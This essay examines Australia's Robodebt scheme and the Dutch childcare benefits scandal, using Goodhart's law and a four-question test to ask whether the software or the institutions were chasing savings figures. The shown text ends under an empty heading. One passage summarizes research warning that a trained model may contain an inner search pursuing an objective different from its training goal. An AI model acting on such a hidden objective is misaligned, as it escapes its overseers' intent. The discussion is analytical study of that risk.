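# Robodebt and the Dutch Benefits Scandal: Was the Software or the Institution Optimizing the Proxy?

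## The two scandals and what it means to optimize a proxy

Robodebt was a welfare-enforcement programme through which the Australian government told hundreds of thousands of people between 2015 and 2019 that they owed it money. The calculation behind many of those debts was unlawful and often wrong. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, or *toeslagenaffaire*, lasted longer and was more complicated. For years the Benefits Office (Dienst Toeslagen, the part of the Dutch tax administration that pays childcare, rent and other allowances) treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, stopped their childcare allowance and demanded back what it had already paid. Both scandals involved software, and both involved governments that had counted in advance on the money enforcement would bring in. Writers on artificial intelligence sometimes cite the two as early cases of a machine harming people by optimizing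 a number, which raises the question of whether the software or the institutions were doing the optimizing.

### Robodebt

Australia pays most income support fortnightly, and the payment shrinks as the recipient's earnings in that fortnight grow. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, wanted to find people who had under-declared their earnings. It had annual income figures from the tax office but often no fortnightly ones, so it used income averaging, dividing a person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights and treating the result as their earnings in each. If the averaged figure exceeded what the person had declared, the department asked for an explanation, and if it received no satisfactory one, it raised a debt. Some debts dated back to the 2010–11 financial year, so a former student or casual worker might have to find payslips from a job held five or six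 years earlier.

Tony Abbott's conservative government introduced the scheme as a budget measure, Malcolm Turnbull's expanded it and Scott Morrison's defended it, as Labor ministers later set out in their foreword to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). The foreword is openly partisan, but its counts come from an exhibit of the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme. There were 220,439 reviews under the scheme before 2017, 681,292 in a phase that began early that year and 247,459 in another from October 2018. About four-fifths of the reviews therefore came after the beginning of 2017, when the Royal Commission judged that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent. The figures count reviews rather than people, and not every review ended in a debt, so they measure the scheme's activity better than the number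 of victims. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, had said "We will find you, we will track you down" on national television in December 2016.

The government did not change course until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and Morrison apologised. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement in 2021, said the government had unlawfully raised more than A$1.7 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, about 381,000 of whom had paid money back. SBS News (2026), in *Robodebt victims share in millions*, reported that some of those affected fell into extreme debt, went without food or died by suicide.

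The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the income provisions of the Social Security Act, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. In the report's preface, Holmes remarked on how far public servants had gone to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings".

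### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal did not arise from a single programme, and it has no launch date. The state pays childcare allowance in advance, based on an estimate of the parents' income and hours of care, and settles the account afterwards. A family with several children in day care could receive more than €20,000 a year. For much of the period from the mid-2000s to 2019, the Benefits Office read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who fell slightly short on proof or payment lost the whole allowance. A parent who had underpaid the day-care bill by a few hundred euros could end up owing tens of thousands.

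Between 2013 and 2019 the office also used a risk classification model, a scoring formula it had trained on earlier files, to help pick applications for manual checks. Officials did the checks and made the decisions that followed.

The scandal became public in 2018. NL Times, in *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), reported that families suffered serious money trouble and divorces, and that the authorities removed children from their parents. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, abandoned the all-or-nothing reading it had until then upheld. A parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020, and Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned a month later. The broader parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy and public services published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind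 to people and law") in February 2024.

### Redress by the end of 2026

Australia's first settlement included A$112 million in compensation. It predated the Royal Commission's findings, and the victims' lawyers went back to court. On 23 June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court approved a second settlement of A$548.5 million, the largest from a class action in the country's history. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each, and the rest is for costs. SBS News put the government's total bill at more than A$2.4 billion, most of it debts that the government began to refund and cancel in 2020.

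Robodebt victims are due to be paid before the end of 2026, and the payments will be tax-free and won't affect other benefits, according to AAP News in *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Parliament passed the necessary law within a week in September, according to the parliamentary record in OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). One dispute remains, because the company that financed the lawsuit has appealed over its own share, as Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

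The Dutch operation covers fewer people and costs several times as much. By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the state secretary's written answers to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Each receives at least €30,000. About 60 per cent had received exactly that after a full assessment of their case, and the average was about €40,400. These main payments totalled a little over €1.7 billion, while the whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion and had a budget of €11.3 billion. The rest of the spending went on things such as parents' debts, help from municipalities, compensation for further damage and almost 1,600 full-time staff.

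Compensation is slow for further damage, which covers losses beyond the standard payment, such as a lost home or years of lost income. Settlements through one of the available routes have averaged more than €76,000. More than 20,000 parents had applied by June 2026, and in March only about 3,300 had a final outcome. The government wants to compensate everyone by the end of 2027. *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) reported in September that the foundation handling many of the claims was closing about 300 a month and needed to close at least 675. More people may also be able to claim, because on 25 November a court in The Hague held the State liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. On 3 December three members of parliament put questions about the ruling to the government (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een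 uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

The number of victims among the 43,753 is disputed. In June 2026, NL Times relayed a report by the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 were not victims. The state had recognised these parents on the ground that the tax administration stopped their allowance without first sending a warning letter, and so gave them no chance to respond. According to NRC's sources, officials had pointed out from the start that a register of such letters existed and that many of the letters had gone out. State Secretary Sandra Palmen rejected this account in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). Palmen argued that the register shows only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent replied, and that only a complete reassessment of every case, which Palmen refuses to order, could settle who was a victim.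 The register cannot prove that any particular parent was treated fairly, but it makes the supposed absence of a letter much weaker evidence of unfairness than the government took it to be.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

In that dispute, a gap in the files stood in for whether officials had given a parent a fair hearing, which was harder to establish. Such substitutes are common in administration. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure, called the *true goal*. A benefits agency's true goal is to pay people what the law entitles them to and recover only what they owe. This is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the correct amounts to compare with the actual ones.

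The Dutch redress operation has the same difficulty. The government's February 2026 progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), described the aim as acknowledging the injustice, compensating for it and helping families get past it. Members of parliament then asked how many people had received enough help to get on with their lives. The state secretary replied, according to the Tweede Kamer record, that no quantitative answer is possible. The ministry can count settlements per month, so it manages by that figure.

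Most proxies work tolerably well, and an office could not function without them. But a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone pushes people or machines to raise it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England. He wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a pattern seen in statistics is likely to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. The regularity he had in mind linked the money supply to incomes and interest rates. It had looked stable in the data, but it broke down when the authorities tried to use it to guide policy. The wording that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities.

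Suppose an agency wants to recover genuine overpayments and judges its enforcement team by the total value of the debts the team raises. At first the team works through the cases with the best evidence, so the total and the amount of genuine overpayments recovered rise together. When those cases run out, the team can investigate harder ones, which takes weeks per file, or accept weaker proof, which takes minutes. Because a false debt adds as much to the total as a true one, accepting weaker proof keeps the total climbing while the recovery of money people owe levels off and the harm to people who owe nothing grows. This can happen without anyone on the team wanting false debts, as long as the team does more of whatever raises the total and no one counts the mistakes.

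Goodhart's law has two conditions, and both matter for what happened in Australia and the Netherlands. There must be pressure to raise the measure, and there must be a way to raise it that is easier than the honest way and does nothing for the goal. If the team could raise its total only by finding real overpayments, pressure from its managers would be harmless, however hard they pushed. Goodhart's law also doesn't cover measures that are wrong without any pressure on them, such as a kitchen scale that has read fifty grams heavy since it left the factory.

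### An estimate, a prediction target and a performance target

In the two scandals, "proxy" can mean at least three different things, and much of the confusion about the scandals comes from treating these as the same.

Averaged income was an estimate of what a particular person had earned in a particular fortnight. An estimate can be badly wrong even when nobody is optimizing it, and income averaging was wrong about anyone whose earnings came unevenly. The remedy for this kind of measurement error is better evidence, such as a payslip, or a rule against acting on the estimate alone.

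The Dutch risk classification model was meant to predict which applications would turn out to contain errors. Future errors are not available as training data, so the model's *prediction target* came from past corrections, cases in which officials had already looked at a file and changed the amount. A correction records an official's decision as well as a fact about a parent. If officials looked harder at some groups, or applied a harsher rule, the record contains more corrections for those groups or under that rule, and a model that predicts the record accurately will reproduce the pattern. Such a model can predict corrections very well and still be a poor guide to who has been overpaid. Adding more data of the same sort would not help, because the fault lies in what the data record.

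Money saved or recovered was a *performance target*. It was a proxy for how well a whole organisation was doing its job, and the people whose work it measured knew about it. In Australia, the government set savings targets and booked the sums in its budget in advance as the yield of enforcement. In the Netherlands, a 2013 business case, an agreement between the parties involved, required extra checks to earn back their funding. An estimate of one person's income does not change because the department would like it to be higher. An organisation, however, can change its methods, its standards of proof and its choice of whom to pursue to meet a target, which is the situation Goodhart and Strathern had in mind.

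These proxies can also be nested inside one another, which makes it hard to apportion blame. An agency might have to choose between an accurate but slow way of estimating income and a crude, cheap one that happens to err in the agency's favour. On its own, the crude method is just a faulty estimate. But if the agency prefers it because of what it yields, pressure to meet the performance target has selected for its errors. The same is true of a prediction model that an agency keeps or drops according to how much money its selections bring in. In either case, someone who inspects only the formula will find an ordinary technical flaw and miss why the agency kept it.

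### Optimizers and the things they make

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about the training of AI models, defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. The paper uses a bottle cap to illustrate the difference between an optimizer and something an optimizer has produced. A cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimizer, because it does not search for ways to do this. Its designers did that when they developed it.

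The distinction is less obvious in trained software, because training is itself a search. A procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model and favours the adjustments that improve a score. The resulting model may be just a fixed formula, as passive as the cap, or it may, in principle, carry out searches of its own when it runs. Hubinger and colleagues worried chiefly about the second possibility, since the inner search could have a different objective from the one used in training. They held that behaviour alone cannot show which kind of model a system is, because the difference lies in its internal structure.

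Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* defines optimization differently. A physical system, including its surroundings, is optimizing if it tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. Builders putting up a house qualify because if some of their bricks are taken, they will fetch more and still finish the house. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies, though very weakly, since it rolls back down after a nudge up the slope. A capped bottle of water does not seem to qualify, because if the water spills, the system doesn't tend to return it to the bottle. On this account, optimization comes in degrees, depending on how many kinds of disturbance the system can withstand.

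Each definition has a drawback when applied to a government department. One requires identifying an internal search algorithm, which nobody can do for a ministry, although budget papers and memos that compare options by their expected yield come close to showing one. Flint's definition doesn't require looking inside, but it is broad enough to include rolling balls, so learning that a department meets it would be of little use. A workable compromise is to define an optimizer as a process that compares options by a score, keeps those that score higher and adjusts when results change.

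### Four questions

That working definition can serve as a test for a piece of software, a person or an office.

1. Does the process respond to a score?
2. Does it have alternatives to choose among?
3. Do the results of one choice change the next?
4. When something blocks one route to a higher score, does the process find another?

The questions about scores and alternatives follow Hubinger and colleagues' description of a search. The questions about results and blocked routes follow Flint's description of a system that recovers from disturbances.

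The first question uses the word "respond" because a score on paper is not enough. Dutch courts can order an agency to decide a case by a certain date, with a penalty payment for lateness. By the end of 2025, judges had given the redress organisation 17,937 such orders, and it had missed the deadline in 14,083 of them. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an effective incentive. Palmen wrote in the letter from the Ministerie van Financiën that this was because the system could not scale up to the number of parents. That bears on the second question as much as on the first, since an office with no faster way to decide cases can do little to avoid penalties for lateness. A number that costs an institution money therefore does not necessarily change what it does, and anyone who claims that a savings target drove an agency has to produce evidence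 that its conduct changed with the number.

A thermostat responds to something like a score, the gap between its sensor's reading and the temperature on the dial. The results of its last action affect its next one, since the heating goes off once the room warms up. But it does not compare its two alternatives, on and off, because a fixed rule ties each reading to one of them. Nor does it find another route when one is blocked. If the boiler breaks down, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat until someone notices the cold, and it never tries anything else, such as closing a window. Its reading can also be a poor estimate of the room's temperature. If the sensor is above a radiator, the room can stay cold while the reading matches the dial. But the thermostat did not look for that spot and would not move there if it could. Whoever put the sensor there made a mistake about a proxy, and the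 thermostat acted on the readings that resulted.

For a salesperson on commission, the answer to all four questions is yes. The commission is the score, and the salesperson chooses which customers to call, which products to push and what to promise about delivery. Salespeople repeat pitches that worked. If the employer forbids discounts, they may offer free installation instead, or persuade a customer who wanted goods in March to sign in December. Sales revenue is a proxy for what the employer actually wants, presumably lasting profit from customers who come back, and the two can diverge, as Goodhart's law predicts. In 2016 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined the bank Wells Fargo after employees chasing sales targets had opened, or applied for, roughly two million accounts that customers may never have authorised. Few people would say that the bank's account-opening software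 had pursued the targets, though every one of those accounts passed through it.

The fourth question does the most to distinguish the thermostat from the salesperson. A rigid procedure can look purposeful until it meets an obstacle, because it keeps producing the same kind of result and that result happens to suit somebody. In a government, the obstacle might be legal advice that a method is unlawful, a tribunal ruling, a shortfall against the budget, or bad press. The evidence is whether the process then stopped, carried on unchanged, or returned in a new form with the same yield.

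The test gives a matter of degree more often than a yes or no. It does not measure harm, since a land mine kills people but fails all four questions, while a charity with a good fundraising team passes them all. It also does not assign guilt, because an office can respond to a score through many small decisions, each defensible, made by people who never see the whole. The result depends on where the boundary is drawn. A sales department may pass when it includes a program for ranking customers, even though the program alone does not, so the code and the institution around it need separate answers.

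The two scandals can be read as cases where the software optimized the wrong goal, on a scale that clerks could not have matched, or as cases where the institution had the wrong goal and used the software as one means of pursuing it.

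## What the Robodebt software calculated

The Robodebt software compared two sets of government records, sent out letters and did some arithmetic. None of this required a computer, and for a year from July 2015, before the online system opened, staff at the Department of Human Services applied much the same rules by hand. The software made it possible to apply those rules to hundreds of thousands of people, and it removed most of the points at which an official might have noticed a mistake.

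### Reviews before 2015

The department had been matching welfare records with tax records since 1991. Richard Glenn's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) gives the fullest account of the process. Glenn was then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, and Centrelink is the department's welfare-payments service. Each year the department sent the tax office identifying details of everyone who had received income support, and got back the earnings that employers had reported for them. It cleaned the data and ignored trivial mismatches, such as an employer's name without "Pty Ltd". It then compared each person's earnings for the year with the total they had declared. If the gap was big enough, the department gave the case a risk weighting, based mainly on the size of the gap and how much of the year the person had spent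 on benefit. It identified about 300,000 cases a year as likely overpayments.

A gap between the two totals doesn't prove an overpayment. Someone who works from July to December and claims benefit from January has half a year's wages on their tax file. They had no reason to declare those wages to the department, because they earned them before they claimed. Their declarations can be honest and still fall A$20,000 or more short of the tax figure.

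Staff investigated only about 20,000 of the highest-risk cases a year. If necessary, a compliance officer contacted the person and asked for payslips. If the person didn't provide them, the officer used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer, then entered the pay for each fortnight into a calculator to see whether the department had overpaid. The officer could add a 10 per cent penalty if satisfied that the person had withheld information or misreported their income without a reasonable excuse.

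The department already used income averaging, but its guidelines allowed it only after an officer had tried "every possible means" of finding the actual figures. The guidelines also warned that averaging over 12 months would give the wrong result for someone who had worked only part of the year. With these limits, averaging apparently produced few overestimates and few complaints, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission.

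### The online process

The online system opened to about 1,000 people in July 2016. The full rollout began in September, and the department was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. The process had five steps.

1. The software re-ran the match between tax and welfare records and opened a case for each discrepancy on its list.
2. It sent a letter to the person's account on myGov, the government's online portal, or to their last known address. The letter gave them 21 days to go online and "confirm" the employment income it listed.
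3. If the person entered their pay for each fortnight, and the figures fell within set tolerances, the software used them. If they entered only some of their pay, it spread the rest of the annual figure evenly over the remaining fortnights. If they simply confirmed the annual figure, or ignored both the letter and a reminder, it averaged the whole amount over the period in which the employer said they had worked.
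4. For each fortnight on benefit, it worked out what someone with that income should have received and compared this with what the department had paid. The excess payments added up to the debt.
5. It sent a debt notice, with the 10 per cent penalty already added if the person had not replied. The department then took the money out of current benefits or tax refunds, arranged repayments, or called in debt collectors.

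Before the software raised a debt, no officer rang the person, asked the employer for payroll records or considered whether the penalty was fair. Staff still saw some cases, such as those where a person's answers fell outside the tolerances. When evidence was missing in a manual review, an officer had looked for more, but the online system used an average of the person's income instead.

Most people's debts were calculated at least partly by averaging their income. In a 2015 pilot, only 40 per cent of those who received a letter contacted the department. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of the people put through the online system (99,404 people) had debts based on averaging, according to the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). For the programme as a whole, Peter Whiteford's *Debt by design* (2021) put the share of debts involving full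 or partial averaging at nearly 70 per cent.

Replying did not always help. Mr S, a complainant in Glenn's report, had worked casual shifts as a security guard and said he claimed benefits only when he had no work. He went online and accepted the tax office's figure because it was the correct total for the year. The software averaged it and raised a debt of A$3,777.43, which the department later reduced to zero.

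### A worked example

Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) A worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, then loses the job and claims the benefit for the other 13. They truthfully declare no earnings while on the benefit and correctly receive 13 × A$500 = A$6,500.

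The tax office has a total income of A$26,000 on record. If the employer reported the whole year as the period of employment, averaging assigns A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 to every fortnight. That income reduces the benefit by 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450. The software calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit and raises a debt of A$5,850 against someone who owes nothing. The 10 per cent penalty brings the demand to A$6,435, which is A$65 less than the total benefit the worker received.

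Now take a second worker, who earns A$1,000 every fortnight, stays on benefit all year and declares only A$600.

| | Half-year worker | Steady worker who under-declares |
|---|---|---|
| Annual earnings on the tax file | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Fortnights on benefit | 13 | 26 |
| Actual earnings in each of those fortnights | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$500 | A$250 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
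| Earnings assigned by averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Debt calculated | A$5,850 | A$5,200 |
| True debt | A$0 | A$5,200 |

The software is exactly right for the steady worker, because the average of 26 equal payments is the same as each payment. But it shifts some of the half-year worker's wages from fortnights when they had a job to fortnights when they didn't. Both workers have the same annual total, so the software can't distinguish them from that figure.

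If the employer in this example had reported the exact 13 fortnights worked, the software would have spread the A$26,000 over only those fortnights and calculated no debt. But employers did not have to report dates more exact than the financial year, and the dates they did give could be misleading. Glenn gives the example of a student who works two weeks in each holiday. The employer may record this as a single job running from the first day to the last.

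Real cases followed the same pattern. Ms H, another complainant to the Ombudsman, left a job in November 2010, moved house and claimed unemployment benefit. Her former employer's record covered the whole financial year, and the software raised a debt of A$5,874.53, which also fell to zero. Deanna Amato had worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and then become a student. Her debt of just over A$3,200 fell to A$1.48 after the department asked her employers for records. Her court case later forced the government to concede that such debts were unlawful.

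Averaging could also err in a person's favour. Suppose someone hides earnings of A$600 a fortnight during 13 fortnights on benefit, then spends the rest of the year neither working nor claiming. The true debt is A$3,250, but averaging halves the fortnightly earnings to A$300 and produces a debt of only A$1,300. Glenn found that some people had benefited in this way. Errors in the other direction were probably more common, because people usually claim unemployment benefit when they have lost work, so the wages that averaging spreads across the year are more likely to come from the months before or after the claim.

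The department had evidence of this before the scheme began. A December 2014 memo, cited by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06 per cent across its files from three tax years. That overall figure understates the increase for the people worst affected, because it includes the debts that were roughly right. A few weeks earlier, staff had tried the method on records from 2010–11, and 94 per cent of cases had shown an overpayment. In the manual reviews of 2007 to 2010, between 17 and 26 per cent of cases had ended without a debt once staff contacted the person. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the test gave nobody a chance to explain, but under the scheme, people who never saw the letter would have no chance to explain either.

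### How many people had irregular earnings

Income averaging would have been a tolerable shortcut if most people on benefits earned about the same every fortnight. The Royal Commission asked Whiteford, a social-security specialist at the Australian National University, whether they did. For the *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), Whiteford analysed government data on people who received any of five payments between 2010–11 and 2018–19. Recipients of these payments made up about 91 per cent of the people the department reviewed from 2016 to 2019.

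Very few benefit recipients with earnings had stable earnings over a financial year, Whiteford wrote in a summary republished by Austaxpolicy. The share was below 3 per cent for people on youth payments, about 5 per cent for those on the main unemployment benefit or the payment for older students, and 5 to 10 per cent for those on parenting payments. Among people with variable income, more than 90 per cent had periods when their income differed from their own average by over A$100 a fortnight, and more than 80 per cent had periods when it differed by over A$200. Under the rules of the worked example, an error of A$200 in one fortnight's earnings can change the benefit by A$100.

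These figures show that the assumption behind the formula was false for nearly everyone to whom the department might apply it. They don't show that 95 per cent of averaged debts were false, because someone with irregular earnings may also have under-declared them. The figures also describe whole financial years, and averaging over a shorter period of employment, with accurate dates, would be more accurate.

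This should not have surprised anyone who worked on social security. In 2018, about half of Australia's casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods. The study year runs from about March to November, while the tax year starts in July, so a typical student's tax year includes a long summer break in which they may work full-time. Governments had also amended the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual jobs, the kind of work for which the formula failed.

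### Whether the code was optimizing anything

On all four questions of the test for an optimizer, the online system resembles the thermostat more than the salesperson.

The Robodebt software calculated a debt in dollars, but nothing in it favoured a larger debt. When a person entered payslips that showed lower earnings, the program returned a smaller debt or none. The closest it came to favouring debts was a rule for answers that differed too much from the tax office's figure. An officer then had to review the case, and the tax figure was used if the person could not support their answer. That rule made debts more likely, but it was a fixed instruction that someone had written in advance. The program used a single method to fill gaps in income data, rather than trying several and keeping the one that raised the most money.

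When the department cut a debt to zero, the correction changed that person's record but not the software's formula. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews federal decisions, repeatedly set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove them. The department fixed the individual cases and otherwise ignored the rulings, according to the overview reprinted by Tasmanian Times. The software could not take a ruling into account unless someone rewrote it. Glenn also asked whether the department had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low. It had not, so anyone who wanted to correct the formula had no running count of its errors to work from.

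The software handled obstacles just as rigidly. If a letter went to an address the person had left years before, the software waited, sent a reminder and averaged the person's income. In early 2017, after weeks of bad publicity, the department's staff added registered post, follow-up phone calls and searches for newer addresses. Staff also produced the scheme's successive versions. Services Australia, the department's successor, lists four between 2015 and 2019, each with a new name, and Whiteford found that averaging continued through every change. If anything was finding ways around obstacles, it was the people who kept redesigning the system, and whether they did so for the sake of a savings figure is a question about them rather than the software.

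The online system also had ordinary bugs. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when the employer's name differed between the two records, as when someone had written "Maccas" for McDonald's. These bugs also caused false debts, but fixing them would not have helped Ms H or Amato, because the averaging worked as designed in their cases.

Reading the rules was not enough to expose that problem. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. Glenn had already examined the rules in 2017 and concluded that the debts were accurate on the information the department had when it made each decision. This was right in the narrow sense that the software divided correctly. But an annual total does not show how much a person earned in any particular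 fortnight, and the conclusion left open whether the department should have acted on so little information.

In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, RMIT University researcher Nataliya Ilyushina compared the scheme to giving a task to an underqualified employee. Ilyushina blamed people for misjudging what the machine could do, rather than the machine itself. That seems right, but the comparison overstates what the software could do, because even an underqualified employee might have begun to wonder, after sending a few hundred demands, why so many people were calling in distress.

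### Selecting the biggest discrepancies

The argument for calling the software an optimizer is stronger for the choice of cases than for the calculation of debts. The department ranked discrepancies by risk and pursued those at the top. Ranking options by a score and keeping the highest is a crude form of search. Because the size of the discrepancy counted towards the score, honest people could move up the list, including anyone who had a high income before they claimed benefits.

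How much this matters depends on how selective the department was, and it became less selective with each phase.

| Phase | Cases selected | Use of averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | About 20,000 a year with the highest risk | By an officer, as a last resort |
| July 2015 to June 2016 | A further 100,000, the next highest in risk | By an officer, if the reply was missing or incomplete |
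| From July 2016 | All the remaining files | By the software, if the reply was missing or incomplete |

The ranking mattered most in the years before Robodebt, when staff investigated roughly one case in fifteen. A high score led to an investigation, in which an officer was supposed to find out what the person had actually earned. The department planned to send every remaining discrepancy above the minimum size through the online system from July 2016, with separate arrangements for people it had identified as vulnerable. It expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17. When every case is due for review, a ranking can at most decide who gets a letter first, so any optimizing by the selection rules had the least effect when the scheme was largest.

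Even in the earlier phases, the ranking would not have fully met the definition of an optimizer. According to Glenn, the matching and selection processes did not change when the online system was introduced. Glenn's account does not suggest that the program adjusted its weightings when a review overturned a debt.

Stronger selection might even have spared people, because the cases at the top of the list looked most like real overpayments. The Royal Commission thought the old manual reviews had probably already recovered most of the money owed for those years. Working down the list meant reaching people with weaker evidence against them. Glenn noted that the final rollout may therefore have included more discrepancies that were not debts.

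That casts doubt on one of the reassuring figures in Glenn's report. About 20 per cent of people who received a letter from the online system were found to have no debt, roughly the same share as under the manual process. Critics had called this an error rate, and Glenn objected, reasonably, that these people had explained a discrepancy and owed nothing. But the figure leaves out everyone who received a false debt and didn't manage to challenge it, so it isn't evidence of accuracy either. And if the later cases really were weaker, a careful process should have cleared a larger share of people than before. The share stayed roughly the same, which suggests that averaging was turning innocent discrepancies into debts.

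The department decided to pursue lower-risk people before it had the software. On 12 November 2014, about twenty months before the online system opened, Jan Bailey, a manager in the department, described the idea in an email that the National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes. The department had matches for 260,000 people for the latest year but only enough staff to review about 30,000 of them. It would continue to give the highest-risk cases the traditional review, which included checks with employers. For people outside the high-risk pool, it would use an automatic calculation without those checks.

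## Who pursued the savings figure in Australia

When Bailey sent the email in November 2014, the department was preparing ideas for the 2015–16 budget. Bailey expected savings elsewhere in the welfare system to cover the cost of the automatic reviews. Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for compliance, replied that the reviews would probably have to pay for themselves. He thought they could, since "the savings over 4 years will likely approach $1b". He suggested keeping that sum available as an offset, a saving that an agency puts forward to match its new spending. Nobody had yet settled how the reviews would work or whether they would be lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reconstructed what happened next from thousands of documents, at times almost minute by minute.

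### From a backlog to a savings estimate

The idea for Robodebt came from a request to simplify reviews, not from a savings figure. Jason Ryman, a director in the compliance branch of the Department of Human Services, made the request to his team in early 2014. They proposed treating the tax office's data as correct unless the recipient could show otherwise, so that officers and employers would not have to search for payroll records. The branch presented this as a way to improve efficiency and reduce red tape. In June, Ryman noted that departmental policy allowed income averaging only as a last resort, but he believed the law did not prevent it.

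The idea then took on another purpose, in the budget. On 14 October officials from Human Services met colleagues from the Department of Social Services to discuss measures for the coming year. The Australian National Audit Office's *Management of selected fraud prevention and compliance Budget measures* explains that Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and the money for benefits, while Human Services delivered the payments. The officials discussed the data matches that Human Services had no staff to review. Ten days later an analyst counted 866,857 of them across three tax years. A draft proposal in December promised that number of reviews, with a row of x's in place of the savings figure. By 9 January 2015 Withnell's draft put the savings at A$1.2 billion, or about A$1,400 per review.

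The Robodebt officials started with a backlog and then estimated how much money they could save by clearing it. The simplest version of the story reverses this order, with a minister naming a sum and officials then looking for people to pay it. Once the officials had their figure, any safeguard that took people out of the backlog also lowered the savings estimate.

Scott Morrison became minister for social services on 23 December 2014, when the proposal was already in draft. A week later Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, briefed him, and he asked for options to protect the integrity of welfare spending, particularly against fraud. In a January interview, quoted in the Royal Commission text reprinted by Tasmanian Times, he said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Withnell put the compliance branch's proposal into the brief for Morrison and noted that the proposal's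 savings would more than pay for everything else in the package. Morrison had asked mainly about fraud, but the largest saving on offer came from what the final brief described as error and low-level non-compliance.

### The legal objection and the reply about savings

Social Services had meanwhile consulted its own experts. On 7 November 2014 David Mason, who worked on means-testing policy, replied that averaging conflicted with the legislation, which assesses earnings fortnight by fortnight. He could not see how anyone would defend the resulting debts in a tribunal or court. On 18 December a departmental lawyer gave more guarded, one-sentence advice that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Two Social Services officials told the National Anti-Corruption Commission how they had reacted when they first heard the proposal. One had found it laughable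 and the other had wanted to swear. Neither had shared this reaction with Human Services, and Social Services did not pass on its experts' conclusions before Christmas.

Social Services objected forcefully in January. On the 20th it wrote that the method did not comply with the law, and two days later its officials discussed the proposal with Withnell by telephone. One of them, Andrew Whitecross, argued that Human Services could use averaging only to spot possible discrepancies, and only for people who had been on benefits throughout the period that the tax data covered. He said Human Services would still need evidence of their earnings in a particular fortnight before concluding that it had overpaid them. He added that small discrepancies were not worth the cost of investigating and did not belong in the savings estimate.

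These limits would have spared the half-year worker in the earlier example, who was on benefits for only 13 of the 26 fortnights. According to Whitecross, whose evidence on this nobody contradicted, Withnell did not dispute the criticisms but replied that Human Services lacked the resources to collect the extra evidence. He also said that it would not achieve the A$1.2 billion if it left out people with small discrepancies or people who had been on benefits for only part of the period. This is the best evidence that the savings estimate influenced the design, because an official who knew of a more accurate method objected that it would bring in less.

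Whitecross left the call expecting never to see the proposal again. Later that afternoon, Withnell had a new version that mentioned neither averaging nor any need for legislation. Social Services asked for the legal warning to go back in, and Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary above Withnell, asked him whether they could accept the change. He suggested replacing "would" with "may", or attributing the opinion to Social Services, and she chose the attribution. Withnell also pointed out that Human Services could do the reviews under the existing rules at a higher cost. Golightly preferred to keep that option "up our sleeve" for later.

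Social Services also objected to the estimate itself. Its officials wrote that the A$1.2 billion figure was at the top of the range of possible overpayments and was unlikely to match what the government would actually collect. The brief that went to Morrison in February put the savings at about A$1 billion, still based on 866,857 reviews.

### Avoiding new legislation

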